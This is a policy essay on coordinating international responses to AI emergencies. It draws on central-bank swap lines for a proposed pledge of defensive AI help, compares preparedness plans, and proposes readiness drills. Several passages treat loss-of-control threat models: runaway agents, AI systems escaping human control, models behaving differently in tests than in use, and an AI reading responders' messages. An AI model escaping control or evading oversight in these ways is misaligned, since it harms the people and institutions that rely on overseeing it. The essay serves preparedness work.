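*The Economics of Liquidity Lines Between Central Banks* (Bahaj and Reis, 2022) reports that banks outside the United States held about $12.7 trillion in dollar assets at the end of 2017, almost as much as American banks. Few of these foreign banks have many dollar depositors, so they borrow dollars for short periods from investors who may pull out in a panic. The European Central Bank (ECB) can create as many euros as it likes to help them, but only the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, can create dollars.

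Suppose one euro is worth $1.25 and banks in the euro area suddenly need $10 billion.

1. The ECB asks the Fed for $10 billion, and the Fed approves the request.
2. The Fed pays the ECB $10 billion and receives €8 billion (10 ÷ 1.25), which it leaves on deposit at the ECB.
3. The ECB lends the dollars to banks, which pledge bonds or other assets as security.
4. After 84 days the banks repay the ECB. The ECB returns the $10 billion to the Fed and gets its €8 billion back.
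5. The ECB also pays interest. At 0.30 per cent a year, this comes to $10 billion × 0.003 × 84/360, or about $7 million.

The second exchange uses the same rate as the first, so neither side gains or loses if the market rate changes in between. If the euro has fallen to $1.10 by then, €8 billion would buy only $8.8 billion on the market, but the ECB still owes the full $10 billion.

The Fed has no contract with a bank in Milan that borrows from the ECB, as the Federal Reserve's *Swap Lines FAQs* (2020) explains. If the bank fails to repay its loan, the ECB bears the loss, which gives the ECB a reason to check its borrowers carefully. It also knows them better than the Fed does. The Fed's remaining risk is that the ECB itself will not pay, which would leave the Fed with euros that had probably lost value. Bahaj and Reis therefore consider a swap line close to an unsecured loan, so the Fed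 has to choose its partners with care.

The central banks set up their swap lines under powers they already had, so they needed no new treaty or parliamentary vote. The Fed's monetary policy committee and its partners' governing bodies approved the lines. There is some debate about how firmly American law supports this lending, but the Fed has used the lines in several crises.

### The record since 2007

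| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | The Fed opens the first crisis lines, for up to $20 billion to the ECB and $4 billion to the Swiss National Bank |
| October 2008 | The Fed removes the limits for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland, and adds Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea |
| December 2008 | Lending peaks at about $586 billion |
| February 2010 | The lines lapse; the Fed reopens the main ones in May |
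| October 2013 | The Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland make their lines permanent |
| 19 March 2020 | The Fed adds temporary lines for nine more central banks |
| May 2020 | Lending peaks at roughly $450 billion |

In 2008, lending through the Federal Reserve's swap lines peaked at about a quarter of the Fed's total assets, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines*. Brookings puts the 2020 peak at $470 billion, slightly above the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas figure cited in The National's *What are currency swap lines and how do they work* (2026).

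All nine central banks added in March 2020 had held swap lines in 2008, so the Fed could reuse its old list and raise the limits. The new limits were $60 billion for six banks and $30 billion for the other three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. Permanent lines, like the Bank of Japan's, were even quicker to use. On 24 March 2020, Japanese banks borrowed $89 billion from the Bank of Japan, far more than on any day in 2008.

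Heavy use does not prove that the swap lines worked. *Central Bank Swap Lines* (Bahaj and Reis, 2021) provides the best evidence. On 30 November 2011 the Fed unexpectedly announced that it would cut its charge for dollars lent through the lines from 1 percentage point above a market interest rate to half a point. A bank that cannot borrow dollars directly can borrow its own currency and exchange it for dollars for a fixed period, but this usually costs more than borrowing dollars directly. Bahaj and Reis used more than 280,000 price quotes to compare this extra cost between five currencies whose central banks had swap lines and five whose central banks did not.

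After the cut, the extra cost fell by an average of 0.28 percentage points in the currencies with swap lines, relative to the others, and by 0.59 points at the expensive end of the market (the 90th percentile). This is consistent with a swap line capping prices, because a bank that can get dollars from its central bank for half a point extra has little reason to pay a trader a full point.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Between 2016 and 2019, the extra cost often jumped at the end of a quarter, when banks adjust their accounts for regulators. It fell back below the ceiling once the central banks' next weekly dollar loans went through. The central banks had set the loan dates months earlier, so they could not have chosen them in response to the market. Banks with access to the lines also bought more dollar bonds after the 2011 cut.

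These results are convincing evidence that the lines make emergency dollars cheaper. They are weaker evidence on whether the lines prevented a collapse in 2008, because Bahaj and Reis excluded that period, when so much happened at once that nobody could isolate the effect of the lines.

### Who got a line and who did not

The Fed first offered swap lines to the central banks of large, rich economies. In October 2008 it added those of four emerging markets, which its policy committee called "large and systemically important", according to Mosler Economics' *FOMC minutes on swap lines* (2008). Transcripts of the Fed's meetings show that officials worried mainly about trouble abroad spreading to American banks. Foreign policy was not an explicit consideration, according to Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* (2026). Bahaj and Reis conclude that the main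 question was whether the borrower would repay the money and use it as intended.

The strength of personal ties also seems to partly explain which countries got help, according to *Bankers' Trust*, a study of cooperation among central bankers. The Fed turned down Iceland, India and Indonesia. Quartz's *Behind the scenes during the Federal Reserve’s wildest year* reports that Turkey also failed to get help, and quotes a Fed official telling the committee that the staff had done everything possible to discourage further requests.

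The swap lines therefore went to countries that were both important to the United States and relatively safe to lend to. OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026) points out that emerging markets valued the lines as a seal of approval. A refusal could presumably do a country some harm, because investors might take it as a sign of weakness.

Countries without a swap line have other options. Since 2020 the Fed has lent dollars overnight to central banks that pledge US government bonds, but this helps only those that already own them. The International Monetary Fund offers credit to countries with sound policies, though few have signed up. China had about 38 swap lines by 2020, mostly to promote trade in its currency, and now has three times as many as the ECB, according to Central Banking's *Swap lines with PBoC outnumber those with ECB by factor of three* (2026). These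 lines are of limited use to banks whose debts are in dollars.

### Can borrowers still count on Washington?

In March 2025 European officials were informally discussing whether the Fed would still lend dollars in a crisis, which few had questioned before. The officials who spoke to Reuters for *Some European officials weigh if they can rely on Fed for dollars* thought a refusal highly unlikely, and the Fed had given no sign of one.

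Later that year the US Treasury offered Argentina a $20 billion swap while President Javier Milei, an ally of President Trump, faced a difficult election. The money came from a Treasury fund long used for foreign policy rather than from the Fed. In the spring of 2026 the United Arab Emirates sought a US swap line. *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Emirati trade minister called this "an elite matter" and not a bailout. The two governments had reached no agreement by mid-June.

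Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, added to the uncertainty in April by telling senators that Fed officials do not deserve "the same special deference" in international finance as in setting interest rates. Foreign central bankers interviewed for Reuters' *World awaits new Fed Chair's vision on independence* (2026) were unsettled but expected no major change, because a dollar shortage abroad would also hurt the United States. In August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the Fed to raise the $60 billion limit on loans against American bonds. Japan planned to use such loans to support the yen. Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) objects that raising the limit would give a foreign government some control over the Fed's finances.

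In *Taking geopolitically motivated US swap lines too far would harm the dollar* (Mazarei and Obstfeld, 2026), two economists at the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, argue that the Treasury should make political loans and the Fed should lend mainly to protect financial stability. They add that unwritten norms are no longer enough to keep the two kinds of lending separate.

The economist Robert McCauley has suggested that 14 central banks with large dollar holdings could lend to one another instead. But Brookings notes that they might have to sell so many American bonds that the Fed would have to step in anyway. The group could not fully replace the Fed, because only the Fed can create dollars.

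*The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank* (Wang, 2026) reports that the five permanent swap lines were still in place in October. They have outlasted several changes of government, probably because the lender benefits too. An AI pledge would likewise be most dependable if the helper also benefited. For example, an American cloud company has a good reason to help a Brazilian bank if the same agents could attack its own customers next.

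### What an AI pledge would contain

Four kinds of help are worth arranging in advance.

The first kind of help to arrange is access to capable models for defenders. Hugging Face lacked this in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its attacker's code. A developer could approve defenders beforehand and give them accounts that allow this kind of analysis. Computing power is also useful, because a victim may have to search months of logs in a night while its own machines are disconnected.

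Expert staff can explain what a model is likely to do next, which would help a hospital whose technicians may never have dealt with a runaway agent. Patching capacity means engineers who can write, test and install repairs. PHP2Shell showed how scarce these engineers are, even for software that most websites depend on.

Below is a draft pledge from an AI developer that also controls data centres. The numbers are illustrative. Other lenders could offer only some of this help.

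1. *Parties.* The developer lends to a national emergency team. The team passes the help on to hospitals, banks and other victims, and answers for how they use it.
2. *Help.* The pledge covers 2,000 AI chips, 50 model accounts, ten specialists working remotely, and five engineers to write and test patches.
3. *Trigger.* The team states in writing that an incident meets the agreed criteria for escalation and exceeds its own capacity.
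4. *Answer.* A tenth of the help starts at once. The developer has two hours to release the rest, and may refuse only if it is under attack itself, the law forbids the help, or it has evidence of misuse.
5. *Use.* The team may use the help only for defence. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer may close any account that someone misuses.
6. *Price.* The first 72 hours are free. After that the team pays cost plus 10 per cent, due within 90 days, and a common fund pays for poor countries.
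7. *End.* Each loan lasts 14 days and can be renewed once. The agreement expires after two years unless both sides renew it.

The first term copies the best feature of a swap line, which is that a local institution vets the recipients. A developer in California cannot judge whether a clinic in Mombasa is genuine, but Kenya's emergency team can, so the developer needs to vet only a few dozen teams instead of thousands of clinics.

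The fourth term is deliberately more generous than a swap line, where the Fed approves every request. That works for central bankers, who can usually reach one another within hours and know what a dollar loan involves. A night manager at an AI developer may want to consult a lawyer first, so the automatic tenth keeps the victim going in the meantime.

The Fed charges slightly more than the market does in calm times, so banks turn to it mainly in a crisis. A similar surcharge would discourage teams from using a pledge as a source of cheap computing. It should not apply in the first days, when the need for a finance ministry's approval could delay the request. The fifth term guards against the use of help for unintended purposes, as when some borrowers used Chinese swap lines to prop up their currencies.

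The five companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power have the equivalent of about 14 million H100 chips. If each pledged a thousandth of its computing power, the reserve would equal about 14,000 H100s, enough to run nearly 900 copies of a trillion-parameter model. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, using the reserve for two weeks would cost about $12 million, while keeping it idle for a year would cost about $300 million. The owners should therefore use the chips for training runs that they can pause when a request arrives.

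Each company can sign such contracts on its own, without a treaty. A promise to help a public emergency team carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement between rivals to stop their models. Export rules are a greater obstacle. The June controls on two Anthropic models would have immediately forced the company to break any such promise to defenders abroad. American developers would need advance permission to keep serving the approved teams, and those teams would be wise to sign with developers in more than one country.

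### Where expertise differs from money

Specialists are less interchangeable than dollars. One who knows how Claude behaves may be little help with a runaway Gemini agent, and even a good specialist may not read Portuguese or understand a hospital's billing system. Pledges should therefore name skills as well as headcounts, for example two people who know a particular cloud system and can work in Spanish. Computing power is closest to money in this respect, though software written for Google's chips may not run on Nvidia's.

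Repayment also works differently. The ECB returns the same $10 billion, so the Fed is no worse off. A lender of engineers and chips gets them back, but it can't recover the two weeks of work and training it lost. It would be reasonable to treat the help as partly a gift and to pay lenders in cash for the rest.

A swap line can calm a market without anyone using it. Bahaj and Reis note that the central banks of Australia and New Zealand never drew on their lines in 2020, but the announcement alone had a substantial effect on market prices. Announcements can work this way because fear drives financial panics. A promise to send engineers will not stop an AI agent that is stealing passwords. The signatories of an AI pledge therefore have to deliver help quickly, and should not expect much from the announcement.

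The most serious difference is that an AI lender can run out of help to lend. The Fed can create dollars for everyone at once, but a company under attack will need its own engineers. Suppose five countries share one team of specialists and each has a 10 per cent chance of needing it in a given month. If their emergencies are independent, at least one country will need the team in about 41 per cent of months, and in four-fifths of those months only one country will need it. If a single flaw hits all five together, the shared team will never be enough. PHP2Shell was this kind of problem, since it affected websites everywhere on the same day.

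Countries can reduce this risk by choosing partners that use different models and software, although a widespread flaw may still affect all of them. Lenders will also want the right to take back their staff and chips. A fair rule might let them recall half at 12 hours' notice, so that a hospital does not lose all its borrowed help at once. If a flaw affects everyone, scarce engineers should work on one patch for all.

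Defenders' accounts could also fall into other hands. An account that helps a hospital analyse an attack would help a criminal improve one, and a foreign government might use it to train a copy of the model. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers prevents their theft, but the victim then has to send stolen passwords and private records to a foreign company. A team may do better to analyse the most sensitive logs with an open-weight model on its own machines and use the developer's model for the rest.

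Lenders should agree on common checks for these accounts. Central banks require different amounts of collateral when they lend out dollars from the Fed, and some banks appear to have borrowed from the Swiss National Bank because its terms were easier. Without common checks, criminals would similarly apply to whichever developer had the weakest ones.

Guarantees can also make people careless, which economists call *moral hazard*. A bank that expects emergency dollars may take more risks with dollar loans. The evidence that swap lines have this effect is mixed, according to Bahaj and Reis. But one study of option prices suggests that the 2020 announcements made investors less afraid of crashes up to ten years ahead, even though the loans lasted three months at most.

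Hospitals are less likely than banks to become careless in this way, because a bank earns extra profit from a risky loan, while a hospital earns nothing from being hacked. But a hospital board choosing between backup servers and a new scanner may buy the scanner and count on outside help. AI developers are a greater worry because they save time by testing less carefully. A developer whose system caused the incident should therefore pay the full cost of the help, including what its victims borrow.

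Lenders could also insist that borrowers keep good logs and install patches promptly. If the conditions are too strict, the pledge will go only to countries that hardly need it, as the Fed's lines mostly did. It would be better to set a few basic conditions and give borrowers two years of help in meeting them.

### Satellite images and oil stocks

Two other standing pledges are comparable. Under the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters, space agencies and satellite operators have agreed to supply images after floods, earthquakes and similar disasters. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which Western governments founded in 1974 after an oil embargo, requires its members to hold emergency oil stocks.

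| | Space Charter | IEA oil stocks |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2000 | 1974 |
| What members pledge | Satellite images and maps, free of charge | Stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports |
| Who can start it | An approved national disaster agency, through a duty officer who answers day and night | The members, acting together |
| Who benefits | Any country, member or not | Members directly; other buyers through lower prices |
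| Legal force | Voluntary | A treaty |
| Use so far | More than 900 activations | Several joint releases, including about 180 million barrels in 2022 |

The Charter is encouraging because American, Chinese and Russian government agencies all belong to it. Since 2012 it has let disaster agencies in non-member countries apply for the right to request images directly. But an image of a flooded town is easy to share and reveals few secrets, and the satellite can still photograph its owner's territory on its next pass. The Charter excludes wars, so members do not have to help one side against another. An AI attack of unknown origin might be an act of war, so rivals would find it harder to agree on when to help.

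The IEA's oil stocks are also a useful example, because the 90-day rule gives each government a number that others can check and the oil is already in storage when a crisis begins. Similarly, a list of ten AI engineers and their on-call hours would be a much stronger commitment than a promise to make "best efforts" to provide them. A binding duty costs money, though. IEA members pay for storage every year and may not need the oil for a decade. China is not a full member of the IEA.

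The easiest things to offer in an AI pledge are patches, lists of suspicious server names and instructions for disconnecting an agent. Like satellite images, these can go to every country because the sender still has them afterwards. Rivals could share them even if they lend each other nothing else. Sharing chips or engineers, like sharing oil, leaves the provider with less, so a company will probably promise them only to partners it has chosen in advance.

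## Judge the existing plans and test them

Warning lines, halt powers and pledges of help each cover one part of a response. Several research organisations have proposed plans for a full response, and China has added AI to its national emergency plan. Most of these plans have not been put into practice, and few countries have rehearsed one with their neighbours.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an American study, was the starting point for much of this work. It examines how well the US government could handle three emergencies: a system escapes human control while speeding up AI research, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, or users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, auditors inside AI companies, an emergency preparedness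 unit, written plans with triggers, and regular drills.

Much of that list is still unfinished. For example, the idea of auditors inside companies has reappeared as government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, but the Act is only a draft. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, describes a government "playing catch-up" with the few companies that have the expertise.

### Four plans on one checklist

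*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Early detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, assumes that binding cooperation on AI is close to impossible for now. It proposes that governments prepare tools to use in a crisis, such as draft treaties in separate modules and emergency powers with defined triggers. As a precedent, it cites an American-led draft on phasing down HFCs, gases used in refrigeration, which was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

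The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, which met in London on 4 December 2025. The 36 experts came from 12 countries and included staff of AI companies and state AI institutes. The recommendations had notable support but were not a consensus. One finding was that many organisations have untested response plans, and that staff may have had no training or have forgotten it.

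Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and sorts them into three degrees by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A *deviation* causes harm below the level that American agencies treat as a national event. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort and expense. *Strict* loss of control means human extinction. To prevent all three, the playbook proposes limiting where a system works, which tools it has and what it may do with them. For example, a hospital might let its agent read the appointment list but not delete it.

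The table applies the same seven questions to each plan. The entries on who is left out are inferences from the plans' design.

| Question | Somani and colleagues | Wilkinson and colleagues | The Future Society | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the alarm? | Developers, and their employees through protected channels | Companies, over emergency channels to governments; outside monitors | Companies, whistleblowers and the public | People and AI tools that monitor the system |
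| Who decides? | Developers first, under their own escalation protocols | Governments, under triggers set in advance | Governments, under thresholds set in advance | Whoever deploys the system, mostly beforehand |
| Who acts? | Developers, with rapid containment measures | AI institutes, allied response teams and developers | Developers and regulators, with advice from AI institutes | The deployer, by limiting tools and permissions |
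| On what authority? | Mainly the developer's own; governments may add reporting duties | Draft treaties and new emergency powers | New laws | The deployer's control of its own system |
| With what resources? | Better tests, tracking of computing power, research on containment | Public money for the institutes, regional crisis centres | More technical staff for regulators | Testing before release, monitoring, alignment research |
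| Who is left out? | Anyone harmed by an altered open-weight model that nobody monitors | Rival powers, at least from the first response teams | Perhaps states outside "like-minded" coalitions | Owners of other systems that the agent reaches |
| Has anyone exercised it? | No; it recommends regular training for developers | No; it recommends table-top exercises | No; it recommends drills and proof of readiness before release | No; it recommends response plans and tests of the models |

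All four plans are sets of recommendations, so nobody could carry them out today, and none gives a hospital in Lima a number to call. Wilkinson and colleagues' plan is the closest to complete, but it depends most on laws and treaties that do not exist. Apollo Research's plan requires the least new law, but its three degrees of emergency are of little use to a duty officer because nearly every emergency that responders can affect falls into the middle one. Other work supplies some of the missing parts. Gomez and colleagues provide escalation criteria, Gruetzemacher matches containment measures to the danger, and Elmgren and Koh suggest which offices should run a communication line between Washington and Beijing.

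The plans differ on what powers the AI security institutes should have. Wilkinson and colleagues want them to have formal crisis mandates, not just an advisory role. The Future Society warns that institutes with enforcement powers could lose their access to unreleased models. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an institute can have a role in a crisis without enforcement powers. It could have the right to join the response to every serious incident from the first hour and the duty to give its assessment within, say, four hours, while a regulator signs any order.

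### China's plan

China's written plans are ahead of most countries'. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and applies the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law.

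1. *Prevention and preparedness.* The company prepares before anything goes wrong.
2. *Monitoring and early warning.* It watches the model's inputs and outputs continuously, preferably with automatic tools.
3. *Response and rescue.* It acts swiftly to deal with the emergency.
4. *Recovery and reconstruction.* It assesses its own response afterwards.

Chinese officials already use these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics, so they would not have to learn a new procedure during an AI emergency, an advantage that none of the four Western plans has.

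In early 2026 Chinese regulators acted quickly to restrict OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread through technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. An agent of unknown origin would be a harder test, because here the state controlled the organizations involved and regulators knew which program to restrict.

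Most Chinese rules still deal with unlawful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Before release, for example, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks too. They would also require each developer to adopt a *frontier safety policy*, which states in advance what the company will do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Few Chinese companies publish such policies. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of 13 developers had published results of risk evaluations.

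Such policies would help, but companies can change voluntary ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The proposal also concentrates on the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, but other countries also need to know the plans for responding to an emergency. TC260 wrote its guide for companies, so the guide cannot settle which Chinese government office would warn Japan or Indonesia about a runaway Chinese model.

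### What 24 countries have in place

Many governments have less in place than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It counts how many countries have "relatively stable arrangements" for each task.

| Task | Countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Detecting and monitoring signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
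| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 of 24 |
| Incident response, coordination, recovery and review | About 40 per cent |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 of 24 |

Countries are thus better at watching for danger and attending meetings than at telling one another about an incident. The gap is wider than it appears in the table, because a warning needs a working office at both ends. Seven countries can form 21 pairs, and all 24 can form 276. If the other 17 have nothing usable, a warning could travel over prepared channels in only about 8 per cent of the pairs.

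The figures are approximate. The assessment uses public information, so it gives no credit for secret plans and may give too much for published plans that nobody has rehearsed. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and several Chinese AI companies contributed, although a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme. The report does not rank countries, which limits the scope for favouritism. The sample probably makes the world as a whole look better than it is, since 13 of the 24 countries are high-income, a group that did better overall, and only three are lower-middle- or low-income.

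### Would a crisis make governments cooperate?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. A visible shock weakens vetoes for a while, and governments use whatever tools are available. Wilkinson and colleagues do not welcome a crisis, and they call their approach "second-best".

The best evidence for these plans is the financial crisis of 2007–08. All the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and a new Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body. Poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed, though the crisis had hurt them too.

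The WannaCry attack of May 2017 gives more mixed support. This malicious program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked their files. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre used its expertise to help coordinate the response, which suggests that an AI institute could do the same without enforcement powers. But some hospital trusts switched off their own systems because central advice had not come early enough, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Britain reformed its arrangements afterwards, but little changed internationally.

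The coronavirus pandemic is evidence against the thesis. It was larger than either of the other crises and threatened everyone, yet governments improvised separately, competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from. Wilkinson and colleagues treat this as the failure that a response to an AI crisis should avoid, but concede that such a crisis might go the same way.

The three cases support the claim that a crisis speeds up existing institutions and rarely creates new ones. The nuclear notification treaty also fits this pattern, since its drafters built on existing guidelines. But the three cases were chosen to illustrate different kinds of response, so they can't show how often crises lead to cooperation.

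An AI incident may well resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis. The harm could fall mainly on one country, the cause could be unclear for days, and rivals could blame each other. After the July attack on Hugging Face, American state attorneys general, the EU's AI Office and California's courts each became involved separately. Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel in September, but they had already agreed to talk about AI in May, before the attack. A failure that froze payments in New York, Shanghai and Frankfurt on the same morning would be more likely to prompt sudden cooperation.

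The thesis is also mostly about the rules that governments write after an incident. A draft treaty is worth preparing because it costs little, but it won't help a hospital on the first night. Contracts, telephone numbers and trained staff can help before any treaty is signed.

### What exercises have found

The most relevant recent exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyber attacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards appeared, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved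 the problem.

The officials had no agreed thresholds, so they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They could not check the developer's account of its own model, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They also lacked a basic assessment of which critical systems were most exposed, and found international negotiations too slow. They thought specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad public warning.

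An American series of exercises went further into loss of control. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. Players advised the president after a cyber attack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

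The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they saw no way to do both. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Many wanted to shut down infected machines, but they did not know which ones were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown.

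Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The results are therefore better evidence of which questions arise than of what a real cabinet would do. The main finding is more credible because the European officials also struggled to establish what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a related exercise about biological misuse. Its proposals include better early warning and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

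Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that AI executives were preparing for the aftermath of a major incident. They expect the most likely incident to be a cyber attack that knocks out services such as banking or the internet, and they are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). The companies may also practise shutting systems down, but a company that has rehearsed only the backlash will be ready to make a public statement before it can identify which hospitals are affected.

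These exercises tested judgement. The players sat in one room, and an expert briefed them on what had happened. Nobody had to find a foreign official at night or get a cloud company to disconnect a machine. The World Health Organization went further in April 2026 with Polaris II, a multinational exercise on how information and staff would move between countries in an outbreak. The World Internet Conference offers it as a model for AI.

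### Four tests of readiness

Governments and companies could run the following tests without a treaty. The pass marks are proposals, not established standards.

| Test | Proposed pass mark | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced call to every focal point | 95 per cent of offices answer within 15 minutes, and all within an hour | Dead numbers, unread inboxes, officers who may not forward a message |
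| Exercise with incomplete facts | Every team sends a first warning within an hour, separates facts from guesses and accuses nobody wrongly; four teams in five make the same decision on escalation | Long debates about whether it is a crisis; guesses that turn into accusations |
| Timed suspension of a harmless program | Every provider cuts the program's outgoing connections within 30 minutes, keeps the disk intact and affects no other customer | Missing contract terms, slow resellers, providers that cannot find the machine |
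| Drill without the main coordinator | One deputy takes over within 15 minutes, and everyone has the deputy's first instruction within an hour | Dependence on one person, office or network; deputies who contradict each other |

A caller phones each office's duty officer at a random hour, including nights and public holidays. The officer reads back a code from a test message, names the agencies that would receive a real one, and confirms that no superior has to approve passing it on. If all 24 offices in a network answer in one round, the organisers can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 12 per cent of such calls would fail. After a year of monthly calls with no failures, that figure drops to about 1 per cent, assuming that the calls are independent. A test like this might have revealed beforehand that a warning could sit unread at Services Australia.

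Organisers could reuse the facts of 16 July in an exercise and give each team a different piece. The victim gets a server name, a cloud company gets a customer's account, and a developer gets an alert with an innocent explanation. One clue is false. Nobody tells the teams the answer, so they can find the source only by contacting one another. Several countries should run the exercise separately with the same facts, because a shared threshold is of little use if they disagree about when to escalate.

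To test the suspension, a tester rents machines from several providers, at least one of them through a reseller, and runs a program that does nothing but send the time to a test server every second. The national emergency team then sends the providers a warning with the program's traces. The last message from each provider's machines shows when that provider cut the connection. Senior managers have to agree to the test beforehand, but the night staff should not know about it. Thirty minutes is a lenient limit for agents as fast as those in July, so ten minutes would be better after the first year.

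**The missing coordinator.** Halfway through a drill, the organisers announce that the lead office is unreachable and that nobody may use its email or chat system. The ban is realistic because an AI system may be reading both. The participants need a written order of succession and another way to communicate. In a version for Washington and Beijing, the direct line would fail and a third country would have to relay the warning.

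Staff who know the pass marks may train only for the test, so the organisers should vary the details each time. The organisers should publish only the overall results, because a list of offices that do not answer at night would be useful to an attacker. An office that fails should get a private explanation and another unannounced call within 30 days. If it fails again, the organisers should tell the other members so they can arrange another way to reach that country.
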